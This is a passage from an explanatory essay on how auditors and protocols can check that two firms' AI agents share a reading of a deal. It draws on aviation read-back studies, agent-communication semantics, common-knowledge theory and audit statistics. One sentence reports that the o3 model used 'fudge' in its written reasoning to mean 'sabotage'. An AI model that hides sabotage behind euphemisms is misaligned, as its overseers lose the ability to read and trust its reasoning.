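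Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, applied a stricter scoring system to 51 hours of radio traffic from five centres. They found substituted or transposed items in 4.0% of pilots' responses, and omissions alone in another 67.4%. Wrong items became more common once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. They recommend at most three topics per message and a separate message for a route clearance.

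Both studies count an error only when the pilot's words differ from the controller's, so their error rates exclude cases where a pilot repeats an instruction perfectly but misunderstands it. Controllers can accept this risk more easily than two firms can, since the Federal Aviation Administration prescribes standard phrases for most instructions. Even so, Prinzo and colleagues found pilots replying with phrases like "Down to two five zero", which could mean a speed or an altitude. The number is right, but the reply doesn't say what it measures, which is also the problem with "400 units".

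Lennertz and colleagues note that sending instructions as text removes read-back errors, although people can still send the wrong text or misread it. Software agents already exchange text, so they gain almost nothing by repeating messages back to each other.

A restatement is good evidence of a shared reading only if a different reading would have produced a different restatement. "400 units by the end of the quarter" fits both firms' readings, but "4,000 single filters will arrive by 31 March" fits only the buyer's. The supplier's agent would then have to object or knowingly accept an order it didn't intend.

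Each agent should work out the consequences from its own records, since an agent that paraphrases the other's message will reproduce the ambiguity. Each should also write its statement before reading the other's, or the second agent may simply approve the first statement, much as the two controllers let a wrong read-back pass. No one has measured the error rate of consequence restatements between agents, but the method closely resembles Liu and colleagues' probe questions, which revealed mismatches in real meetings.

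### Making agents slow down

A firm could also add an agent to make the others pause and question their assumptions. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) tested such agents. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents solved two kinds of puzzle, and a small Llama 3 model intervened in every turn.

In one puzzle, four cards show, for example, D, A, 4 and 7. The group has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but people often choose the 4. A typical intervention is to ask whether the 4 can reveal anything about vowels. In the other puzzle, the group works out the weights of five blocks.

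Nath and colleagues trained the intervening model in six ways and ran 50 ten-turn conversations with each version on each puzzle. The best version for the card puzzle was trained with a method designed for this purpose, which trains the model on an explicit description of the group's disagreement. Groups with this version found the right cards 48.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% to 41.8% for groups with the other versions.

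The block puzzle shows that measuring success by how much a group agrees on can be misleading. Groups whose intervening model was trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method, ended with more shared conclusions than groups with the specialised version (5.7 against 5.1). But an average of 16.6% of their shared conclusions were wrong in each turn, compared with 7.1% for the other groups.

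These experiments don't establish that slowing down helps, because every group had an intervening agent. In a second condition, the researchers told the groups to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. Groups with the specialised version of the agent did even better, solving 52.6% of the card puzzles and ending the block puzzle with 8.3 shared conclusions. Nath and colleagues suggest that repeating and rephrasing claims helped the groups converge. That possibility makes it harder to credit the advice itself.

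GPT-4o judged what each group agreed on from the conversation, so it would have counted two agents as agreeing even if they used the same words with different meanings. A general instruction to reflect probably wouldn't have prevented the misunderstanding in the filter deal either, since neither agent doubted its own meaning of "unit". A pause is more likely to help if the agents use it to state how many filters they expect.

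### Fields for units, dates and identifiers

A form can require this information every time, but the firms also need to check that the entries are true. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 even though its documents specified the correct unit.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file describing small thruster firings. The specification required each impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds, and the navigation software read the file that way, but the program that produced it used pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

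The spacecraft also fired these thrusters 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors built up over the nine-month journey. The last planned course correction aimed for a closest approach to Mars of 226 kilometres. Later calculations put the actual closest approach at 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres NASA considered the minimum survivable distance.

The navigators had signs of trouble months earlier. They began using the files in April 1999, and within about a week it was clear that the numbers understated the effect of the firings. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of using the project's formal process for reporting problems. The spacecraft's own software used the right units and sent its calculations to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board concluded that comparing those figures with tracking data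 early on might have exposed the error. It also found no sign of a complete test from the thruster program through to navigation. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) added that neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification.

Two firms could repeat this mistake even with a field labelled "individual filters". If the buyer's agent copies 400 from a purchasing system that counts boxes, the label makes a wrong number look more trustworthy. The unit should come from the same record as the number. Software should either reject a number without a unit or convert it by a rule that both firms can inspect. The firms also need an independent check, such as comparing the number of filters with the shipment's expected weight.

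### What agent protocols specify about meaning

Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 protocols for agent communication. Most had good support for delivering messages and defining their format, but few did much to establish that both agents understood a message in the same way. These ratings are from their comparison:

| Protocol | Clarifying requests | Aligning context | Verifying meaning |
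|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |
| Agora | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Predict and Explain Protocol (PXP) | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

The researchers based the ratings on their interpretation of official specifications and stated design goals, and didn't test whether agents using these protocols misunderstood each other less. They credit A2A for letting agents ask for clarification before acting. In the survey's example, an agent asked to book a flight to Springfield asks which one the user means, because it knows of more than one. But the supplier's agent has only one kind of F7 on record, so it would have no reason to ask.

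PXP comes closer to a consequence restatement. Each message contains a prediction and an explanation. The recipient compares both with its own, ratifying the message if both match and rejecting it if neither does. The supplier's agent might predict 400 filters because its catalogue lists single filters, while the buyer's agent might predict 4,000 because its list has boxes of ten. However, PXP was designed for people and language models analysing data together, so firms would have to adapt it for contracts.

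Agora is useful for repeat business. Two agents negotiate in ordinary language and write the result into a document, which later messages identify by its hash. An order in May could cite the definition of "unit" agreed in February, and the agents could renegotiate if something had changed.

Yuan and colleagues recommend that protocols define units, identifiers and time zones in a form software can check, along with the conditions that must hold before and after an action. Otherwise, developers add their own definitions in prompts and connecting software, and other firms may not share them. But the formal shared vocabularies that agent languages relied on in the 1990s and early 2000s proved rigid and expensive to maintain, so it is more realistic for two firms to define only the few fields that determine what arrives, when, and at what price.

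### The filter deal with all three checks

Suppose the firms run all three checks in mid-February. The term test starts with 400 loose F7 filters on a pallet, and the agents disagree about whether the filters complete an order for 400 units. They also disagree about whether a delivery on 20 April arrives by the end of the quarter. A contradiction about the product being ordered is enough reason to define the word, so the auditor can act without testing 52 events. Approving a term, by contrast, takes a long run of agreement.

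The supplier's agent then drafts the offer without either term:

| Field | Original wording | Supplier's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Product | F7 filter | The supplier's catalogue number for a single F7 |
| Quantity | 400 units | 400 individual filters |
| Price | 12 euros a unit | 12.00 euros per individual filter |
| Total | 4,800 euros | 4,800.00 euros |
| Delivery | By the end of the quarter | At the buyer's warehouse by 30 April 2027, 17:00 local time |

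Before the buyer's agent sees this draft, both agents write down what they expect. The buyer's agent writes that 4,000 single filters will arrive by 31 March at 1.20 euros each. The supplier's agent writes that 400 will arrive by 30 April at 12 euros each. For an order of this size, comparing these two sentences would have been enough to reveal the misunderstanding without the term test, and it takes the least work of the three checks.

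The firms now find that they may have no deal. The buyer's ceiling of 13 euros for a box of ten is 1.30 euros per filter, about a ninth of the supplier's price. At 12 euros each, 4,000 filters would cost 48,000 euros, so the buyer's agent should return the decision to its purchasing manager. If the manager agrees to buy 400 filters at that price but still needs them by 31 March, the supplier's agent has to check its stock again, because its first query covered dates up to 30 April.

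## Whether a log can certify shared understanding

Two firms that test their terms and restate their deal will have a fuller record than the original six messages, and one of them may want to use it to prove that both sides meant the same thing. Whether it proves that depends on what it contains and on how much "understanding" has to cover.

### One transcript from two pairs of firms

Two pairs of firms could exchange the same six messages even if only one pair interpreted them the same way. In the first pair, both firms count single filters and use calendar quarters. In the second, the buyer counts boxes of ten and the supplier's quarter ends on 30 April.

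Suppose a checker reads only the transcript $u$ and reports a mismatch with probability $q$. Both pairs produce the same transcript, so $q$ is the same for both. The checker is wrong about the aligned pair with probability $q$ and about the mismatched pair with probability $1-q$. These error probabilities always add up to 1, so making the checker more reliable on one pair makes it less reliable on the other.

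This proof applies to a person, a simple program and the most capable language model, because its only assumption about the checker is what the checker reads.

Usually one kind of pair is more common than the other. Let $m$ be the probability that the readings differ, given the transcript and everything the auditor knows about such deals in general. The chance of a wrong verdict is

$$(1-m)\,q + m\,(1-q).$$

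This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest value lies at one end. Never reporting a mismatch gives an error of $m$, and always reporting one gives $1-m$. The best achievable error is the smaller of the two, $\min(m, 1-m)$.

Suppose 1,000 deals produced the same six messages as the filter deal, and 30 of them hid a mismatch. A checker that passes every deal makes 30 errors, one that flags every deal makes 970, and one that tosses a coin makes about 500. The best checker passes every deal, so it is right 97% of the time but finds none of the mismatches. A better model could help the auditor estimate $m$, but it couldn't make fewer than 30 errors.

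A standard definition of knowledge in computer science leads to the same conclusion. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) treat a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that would give it the same view. An auditor who has only the transcript has the same view of both pairs, so the auditor doesn't know that the aligned pair is aligned.

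### Strong evidence without proof

The proof rules out certainty about this transcript, but a transcript can still make one reading far more probable than another. By Bayes' rule, reading it multiplies the odds of a mismatch by

$$\frac{P(u \mid \text{readings differ})}{P(u \mid \text{readings match})}.$$

For example, suppose that 10% of F7 buyers count boxes, and that filters of this kind normally cost about 12 euros each. Buyers who count single filters accept a price of 12 euros half the time. Most buyers who count boxes would be surprised to get ten filters for 12 euros and would ask about it, so only one in 50 accepts without a question. A buyer's acceptance without a question lowers the odds of a mismatch from 1:9 to 1:225, or from a probability of 10% to about 0.4%.

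Whether 0.4% is low enough depends on the stakes. If a clarifying question costs 5 euros and always exposes a mismatch that would otherwise cost 2,000 euros, asking is worthwhile whenever $m$ is above 5/2,000, or 0.25%, so at 0.4% the auditor should still ask. The buyer in the filter deal is one of the rare ones that accept, and nothing in its messages distinguishes it from the others.

Firms can also prevent the two pairs from producing the same transcript by having each agent restate how many single filters it expects. The two-pairs argument therefore severely limits an auditor who arrives afterwards, but it limits firms much less if they can still decide what their agents write.

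A restatement like this works only if both sides mean the same thing by "single filter" and "31 March". That is a safe assumption for most firms, but every certificate based on words depends on a similar one.

### What complete records add

Private context helped Liu and colleagues' question-writing models a great deal, and in the filter deal the item list and the catalogue are enough to tell the two pairs apart. In Halpern and Moses's terms, a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know it. The buyer knows that its unit is ten filters and the supplier knows that its unit is one, so they have distributed knowledge that their readings differ, even though neither of them knows it.

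Their example from computing is deadlock, where several programs wait for one another and none can proceed. The information that reveals a deadlock is spread across the system before any single program has it all, and a detection algorithm combines it. A cross-party check does the same with two firms' records. However, the definition includes everything that follows from the combined information, even if nobody has worked it out, so an auditor can hold both firms' files without having found the mismatch.

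Incomplete logs bring the original problem back, because no checker can separate two readings that fit the surviving records equally well.

An auditor also has to interpret the records. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a finding that o3, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, consistently used words like "fudge" in its written reasoning to mean "sabotage". An auditor who assumed the word had its ordinary meaning would have misread even a complete log. The auditor could correct the mistake by comparing the word with what the model did next, but some philosophers argue that even unlimited evidence of this kind doesn't settle what a word means.

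### Rabbits, filters and a permutation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist learning an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the evidence just as well, since one is present whenever the other is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and with a suitable translation of that word, either meaning of "gavagai" could fit the speaker's reply.

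Quine concluded that two translation manuals could conflict even if both fit everything the speakers have said or would say, so a longer log wouldn't resolve the conflict.

Hilary Putnam made a related argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which a catalogue of three products can illustrate. F7 is a filter, G2 is a gasket and H4 is a hose. The filter and the gasket are in stock, and the hose isn't. We can shift every name along by one, so that "F7" refers to the gasket, "G2" to the hose and "H4" to the filter. We can shift "in stock" in the same way, so that it applies to the gasket and the hose.

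| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F7 is in stock | The filter is among the filter and gasket | The gasket is among the gasket and hose | True |
| G2 is in stock | The gasket is among the filter and gasket | The hose is among the gasket and hose | True |
| H4 is in stock | The hose is among the filter and gasket | The filter is among the gasket and hose | False |
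| Exactly two products are in stock | The filter and gasket are | The gasket and hose are | True |

In general, let $\pi$ be any permutation of the things in the world. If a name refers to $a$ and a predicate applies to the set $P$, reinterpret them as $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(P)$. Then

$$a \in P \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \pi(a) \in \pi(P),$$

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The same shift works for relations such as "heavier than", and therefore for the longer sentences that people build from these parts. An item list, a transcript and an agent's written reasoning are all made of sentences, so adding them to the log doesn't rule out the shifted interpretation. Putnam extended the argument to what would be true in other possible circumstances.

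A supplier with the shifted interpretation still puts the same filters on the same lorry, not gaskets, because the shift also applies to the word "send". The shift changes only the account of what the supplier's words refer to.

A common objection is that "F7" refers to filters because filters caused somebody to create the catalogue entry. Putnam replied that the word "caused" can be reinterpreted like any other. David Lewis objected in 1984 that the causal link itself would fix the reference, whatever the word "caused" refers to. Philosophers still disagree, but an auditor doesn't have to settle the question to certify a deal.

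### Differences that cannot affect a delivery

A firm gives the same answer to every question under the usual and shifted interpretations, so no probe question could reveal the difference. It also accepts the same goods, so no delivery could disappoint anyone because of the difference. This makes the difference irrelevant to a deal, since the filters and payments that firms contract for are the same either way.

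The mismatch in the filter deal is different because the two readings disagree about a count, and a permutation preserves counts. If exactly two products are in stock, exactly two are still in stock after a permutation, and no permutation turns 400 single filters into 4,000. The sentence "More than 1,000 single filters will arrive" is true on the buyer's reading and false on the supplier's.

This reply to Putnam covers only differences that can *never* affect conduct, which are easy to confuse with differences that haven't affected it yet. If two firms had completed ten earlier orders, each delivered well before either firm's quarter ended, all ten would fit both calendars, but an eleventh delivered on 20 April would not. Even a long record of smooth trade supports a shared reading only for circumstances like those in the record.

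The term test that Schoenegger and colleagues propose follows the same practical approach, since two agents can pass it without identical internal representations. An outsider can also use the recorded answers to recompute whether a term passed.

### Why acknowledgements never finish the job

Even if both agents interpret a deal the same way, each may be unsure whether the other knows the deal is final. The filter deal ends with the supplier's "Confirmed", and the supplier's agent never learns whether this message arrived. It could ask for an acknowledgement, but then the buyer's agent wouldn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

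Halpern and Moses analyse this regress. Let $E\varphi$ mean that everyone in a group knows the fact $\varphi$, and $E^2\varphi$ that everyone knows that everyone knows it. The group has *common knowledge* of $\varphi$ when this holds at every level:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Their main example is an old problem about two generals camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A needs to know that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement, but B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge.

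No number of messages is enough, which a short proof by induction establishes:

1. With no messages delivered, B doesn't know about the plan, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Suppose that $k$ delivered messages aren't enough but $k+1$ are. The general who sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The plan guarantees that either both generals attack or neither does. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message gets lost.
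4. The last message was unnecessary, so $k$ messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption in step 2.

A general theorem shows that messages can't create common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed. A fact can be common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge had no messages arrived. Two generals who share a perfect clock can still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

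Reliable delivery doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds, and nobody can tell which. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds, so the process never ends. A shared clock and a timestamp on the message would produce common knowledge after $\varepsilon$ seconds. But real clocks and delivery times are always slightly uncertain, so Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems can't strictly attain common knowledge of anything new, and the same reasoning applies to people.

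People and computers nevertheless make agreements all the time. Halpern and Moses explain this by showing that strict common knowledge corresponds to acting at the same instant, which few tasks require. Often, everyone only needs to learn a fact within a short interval, or by a stated time on their own clock. A supplier with weeks to pack an order, for example, doesn't need to act at the same instant as its customer and can simply ask for a receipt. Generals who accept a small risk can also use a protocol that makes a joint attack very likely. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead revises the definition of common knowledge so that economists' analyses still work where the traditional kind doesn't arise.

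### Delivery and meaning

The acknowledgement problem concerns whether messages arrive, not what the parties mean by them. Either problem can occur without the other:

| | Readings match | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties know the last message arrived | A sound deal | The filter deal with a receipt for every message |
| One party doesn't know whether it arrived | The two generals | The filter deal as it stands |

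The generals' problem assumes that both generals mean the same thing by "dawn". In another puzzle, a father makes an announcement to his children, and Halpern and Moses assume that they all hear and understand it. The only remaining obstacle is uncertainty about when each child understands it.

Two firms with a perfect connection could have common knowledge that they exchanged the words "400 units" and still expect different numbers of filters. An auditor shouldn't cite the theorem as proof that agents can't interpret a message the same way, or treat a full set of receipts as proof that they do.

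Halpern and Moses also describe two sources of common knowledge that Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall identified. One is being present together at an event, which is hard to reproduce by sending messages. The other is belonging to the same community, as when licensed drivers all know what a red light means. In software, the equivalent of community membership is information that every agent has before it joins the system. Two firms could load one definition of "unit" into both agents before negotiation begins, although they would still have to check that the agents use it.

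### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

People often act as if they had common knowledge and come to no harm. Halpern and Moses use a condition called *internal knowledge consistency* to explain when this works. Beliefs meet the condition if the parties will never observe anything that contradicts them. More exactly, all the beliefs must be true in some subset of the system's possible histories, and every sequence of events that any party could observe must occur somewhere in that subset.

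For example, several computers may work through a task in phases and switch between phases at slightly different moments. If no computer ever receives a message from a phase other than its own, each can safely assume that they all switch at once. The assumption is false, but no computer will encounter anything that contradicts it.

Until the filter deal closes, the agents' belief that they agree also meets this condition. The buyer's agent would have observed the same things if the supplier had sold boxes of ten and used calendar quarters, and so would the supplier's agent if the buyer had wanted single filters by 30 April. A hidden mismatch produces a log in which neither agent meets a surprise, so such a log can't certify a shared reading.

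Even the delivery may not contradict the buyer's belief that the firms understood each other, because a supplier that shared the buyer's reading could still ship late or pack too few filters. If the possible histories include such mistakes, the buyer can keep that belief and conclude that the supplier performed badly. This is why the buyer's first response on 1 April is to complain about lateness.

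The computers' false assumption is harmless because no one ever encounters its consequences. The buyer, by contrast, ends up 3,600 filters short. An auditor therefore has to ask both whether anything has contradicted a belief so far and what would happen if it were false.

### The dispute over agent communication languages

Designers of software agents faced a version of the certification problem in the 1990s. They wanted standard languages that would let agents from different makers communicate, and they labelled each message with a type such as "tell" or "request". Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defined the message types in one of these languages, KQML, by the agents' states of mind. If agent A tells agent B that it is raining, A must believe that it is raining and know that B wants to know.

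An outsider can read an agent's message but can't observe whether the agent believes it. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) treats this as a testing problem, in which the task is to determine whether a given program obeys a language's definitions. A standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) required the sender of an "inform" message to believe its content. But nobody knew how to establish what an arbitrary program believed in the standard's sense, so nobody could test whether the program complied.

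Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that depends on the program's state. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole system in which the agent's own state is the same as it is now. Halpern and Moses define knowledge the same way when a processor's view is its current state.

The approach works on a small example. A program sets $x$ to 5 and promises another agent not to announce that $x$ is greater than 6 until $x$ equals 7. It then adds 1 to $x$ until $x$ exceeds 6, and makes the announcement. The program knows the value of $x$ because $x$ is one of its own variables. An auditor with the code can therefore prove that the program kept its promise and announced only what it knew.

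This kind of proof would help little with the filter deal. It requires a program that an auditor can translate into logic line by line, and a large language model's weights don't provide one. More importantly, Wooldridge sets requirements only for the sender. Ideally, the recipient of an "inform" message comes to know its content, but the standard doesn't require this. The supplier's agent could truthfully report 400 units in stock and pass the test, even if the buyer's agent took the message to mean 400 boxes.

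### What public commitments settle

Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. His 1999 paper *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid. Similarly, pressing "submit" in an online shop counts as authorising a charge.

In the formal version, $C(x, y, G, p)$ means that $x$ is committed to $y$ that $p$ holds, within a group $G$ whose rules apply to both. If the supplier promises delivery, $x$ is the supplier, $y$ is the buyer and $p$ is the statement that the delivery will happen. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh adds that with every message the speaker also publicly claims to be sincere and to be justified in making it. Nobody can observe sincerity, but if an agent contradicts itself a moment later, the others have grounds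 to challenge its sincerity.

This helps an auditor a great deal. The transcript can show who committed to what and when, and the delivery record can show what happened next. The auditor doesn't have to inspect a model or rely on its output about its own beliefs, and the supplier can't escape a promise by arguing that its agent never intended to keep it.

The idea is still in use. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches define communication by publicly observable facts, such as which commitments agents have created, delegated or discharged. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes recent systems that bring commitments back into communication between language-model agents, for example through certificates and negotiated protocol documents.

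These commitments don't settle the meaning of $p$. Singh defines the message types but not the *content language*, which describes the subject of the deal. Both firms can therefore accept that the supplier committed to "400 units by the end of the quarter" and still disagree about whether the April delivery fulfilled that commitment. Singh mentions related work on institutions that also specify what terms mean in a trading community, so firms could combine public commitments with a shared vocabulary.

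FIPA's language let a message specify a vocabulary. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that this named the problem "without solving it", and criticises MCP and A2A on similar grounds, much as Yuan and colleagues did.

Agents can also disagree about their commitments for reasons unrelated to meaning. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, point out that this can happen simply because messages in a distributed system don't arrive immediately. For example, a buyer's cancellation might cross with a supplier's acceptance, leaving only the supplier convinced that they have a deal. Comparing the two firms' lists of commitments would expose this problem but not the filter mismatch, because in that case both lists would contain the same sentence.

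### Enough for current purposes

Clark and Brennan's standard, understanding sufficient for current purposes, is much easier to meet than perfect understanding. An auditor has to change one part of it, however, because it requires only that both sides believe they have understood each other, as the agents in the filter deal mistakenly did. A certificate should require the agents' readings to match as closely as the purpose of the deal demands.

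The firms can apply Abbaschian's threshold for material differences by listing the outcomes that matter and setting the largest difference they would accept for each. For an order of filters, the quantity has to match exactly, and the delivery dates might have to agree to the day. A hospital ordering filters for an operating theatre might add the filter grade and the batch number. The certificate would then cover only the listed outcomes.

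Different kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Claim | Transcript | Full logs from both sides | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties exchanged these words | Yes, if the copy is authentic | Yes | No |
| The last message arrived | Only if a later message shows it | Yes, if the recipient logged it | No |
| A party made a commitment in these words | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent relied on a particular definition | Rarely, unless it wrote the definition down | Yes, if its tool calls or actions show it | Only indirectly |
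| Both readings of a listed outcome matched at closing | As a probability | Yes, if each side's records allow only one answer | As supporting evidence, if the tests took place at the time |
| The parties will apply a term alike to new events | Weakly, from past use | Weakly, from past use | Yes, within a stated error rate, for similar events |
| Every possible reading of every term matches | No | No | No |
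| The parties' words have the same reference in Putnam's sense | No | No | No |

Each "yes" for the logs assumes that the logs are authentic and complete enough to support the claim. The "yes" for behavioural tests assumes that the agents answer honestly and that their definitions haven't changed since.

Proving that two parties disagree takes much less evidence than proving shared understanding, because one relevant difference is enough. An auditor could have certified in February that the two firms expected different numbers of filters, given the item list, the catalogue and evidence that each agent had used its own firm's record.

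## Reporting an audit and settling a mismatched deal

For a single order, an auditor can compare both firms' records and certify the outcomes on which they match. A company whose agents close thousands of orders will usually pay to have only some of them checked, so the auditor must work out how well the result applies to the rest.

### When the sample is clean

Suppose an auditor draws 300 exchanges at random, checks each one perfectly, and finds no hidden mismatch. The rate across all the exchanges may still be above zero. If a share $p$ of them hide a mismatch, the chance that $n$ random exchanges include none is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

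$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 300 exchanges, the limit is about 1%.

Real checks miss some mismatches. If a check finds only a fraction $s$ of them, each exchange produces a finding with probability $ps$ instead of $p$, and the limit rises to

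$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

| Share of mismatches the check finds | Limit after 300 clean exchanges | Clean exchanges needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 300 |
| Half | 2% | 600 |
| A quarter | 4% | 1,200 |

A check of the messages alone would find almost no mismatches like the one over "unit". If it caught one in a thousand, finding none in 100,000 transcripts would still be consistent with a mismatch rate of 3%.

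The auditor can estimate $s$ by copying past orders, planting mismatches in the copies by altering one side's item list or calendar, and counting how many the check exposes. If it exposes 20 out of 40, the best estimate of $s$ is 0.5, but the true value could be as low as 0.37 by the same Wilson formula that gave the limits for testing terms. Using 0.37 raises the limit from 600 clean exchanges from 1% to 1.3%.

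The rule also assumes that the exchanges are independent. Orders between the same two firms usually draw on the same item list and catalogue, so they tend to be all sound or all mismatched. If 300 orders came from ten pairs of firms, the auditor would have ten independent results, and the limit would be about 26% of pairs.

If the auditor confirms one mismatch, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, because the limit is now the rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of producing at most one finding. With 600 exchanges and $s = 0.5$, that limit is 1.6%.

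### When the check raises flags

A check on a large sample will usually flag something, and some of the flags will be wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses the test's *sensitivity* (the share of real cases that it flags) and its *specificity* (the share of healthy cases that it passes). For an audit, a case is an exchange with at least one hidden mismatch. If the sensitivity is $Se$ and the specificity is $Sp$, the expected share of flagged exchanges is

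$$f = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp),$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Take an illustrative check with a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.97. If it flags 5% of exchanges, the estimated rate of mismatches is 0.02/0.51, or about 3.9%. In a sample of 1,000, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mismatch | 21 | 18 | 39 |
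| No mismatch | 29 | 932 | 961 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is fairly close to the true rate only because the false alarms happen to make up for the missed cases. A flagged exchange has a 42% chance of hiding a mismatch, so the auditor should investigate further before reporting a mismatch. An exchange that passed still has a 1.9% chance of hiding one.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.98, the same flag rate would give an estimate of 5.8%, and with 0.95, false alarms would account for every flag. Sampling error alone puts the mismatch rate between 1.3% and 6.6%. A safer method is to follow up each flag with both firms and count only the confirmed mismatches. Dividing 21 confirmed mismatches by 1,000 exchanges and then by the sensitivity of 0.54 also gives 3.9%, and the auditor does not need to know the specificity.

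The auditor should measure the check's sensitivity and specificity in a trial that includes both clean orders and planted mismatches, rather than take them from a published benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured recall per planted mismatch, in dialogues that each contained two to four. A check that finds each mismatch 54% of the time, independently, would flag about 90% of exchanges that contain three. Recall per mismatch can therefore understate how often a check flags a bad exchange, though it can also overstate it if real mismatches are harder to find than planted ones. Because every dialogue had mismatches, the benchmark gives no specificity for whole exchanges.

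### Wording the result

Suppose an online marketplace asks for an audit of orders like the filter deal. A short statement could read:

> The auditor drew 600 orders at random from the 5,000 first orders that buyers' and suppliers' agents closed on the marketplace between January and June 2027. A language model wrote five questions about the outcome of each order, and each side answered them separately before delivery. The answers differed on 18 orders. In all 18, both firms' records supported the same reading, so the auditor confirmed no mismatch. In a trial on 40 past orders with planted mismatches, the same procedure exposed 20. If it also exposes half of real mismatches, at 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the 5,000 orders hide a mismatch that would change the goods, the cost or whether delivery is on time. If it exposes only 37%, the lowest share that fits the trial, the limit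 is 1.3%. The auditor assumed that the orders were independent when calculating these limits. The audit does not cover later orders or certify any single order.

If the marketplace wants to shorten this, a fair version is "no confirmed mismatch in 600 orders, and at 95% confidence a rate of about 1% or less". Saying "the agents understood each other" would claim more than anyone could establish from a log. The 95% means that an auditor who used this method on many sets of orders would set the limit too low for about one set in twenty.

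Including only first orders avoids counting the same pair of firms more than once. But one supplier can still appear many times with different buyers, and a misleading catalogue entry could affect all of those buyers, which is why the statement refers to independence.

### After a finding

When the auditor confirms a mismatch, both firms should stop anything that is hard to undo, such as shipping, paying for or promising to resell the goods. *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960), a New York federal case, shows what can happen if they don't. A Swiss company had ordered frozen "chicken" under two contracts with a New York seller. On 28 May 1957 the buyer found that the larger birds in the first shipment were stewing chickens, not the young birds it wanted for broiling and frying, and protested by cable.

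The seller answered that it had "chicken" and "broilers" ready under the second contract, and asked whether to ship them. The buyer told it to ship, and insisted on "chickens" according to the contract. Both firms knew by then that they disagreed about the word, but they kept using it. The second shipment left on 29 May with more stewing chickens, and the seller had to stop them at Rotterdam.

After the pause, the auditor should show both firms the differing answers at the same time, along with the record behind each one. For the filter deal, the message could be "The buyer expects 4,000 single filters by 31 March. The supplier expects to send 400 by 30 April." The auditor shouldn't say which firm is right, because it has established only that their answers differ.

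The firms then agree on a corrected term that doesn't contain the disputed word, and each agent restates what will now happen. Somebody with authority, such as the buyer's purchasing manager, should approve the result. The old wording should stay on file beside the new, with the date and reason for the change.

Finally, the auditor looks for other deals that used the same term. The buyer may list other products by the box, and the supplier's other customers may also assume calendar quarters. Completed orders are worth checking too, because staff may have recorded an earlier mismatch as a short delivery. Mismatches found this way don't belong in the estimated rate, because the auditor didn't pick these deals at random.

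### How courts decide without a shared meaning

If the firms can't agree on a correction, a court may have to decide what they owe each other. It can do so without establishing that they ever meant the same thing.

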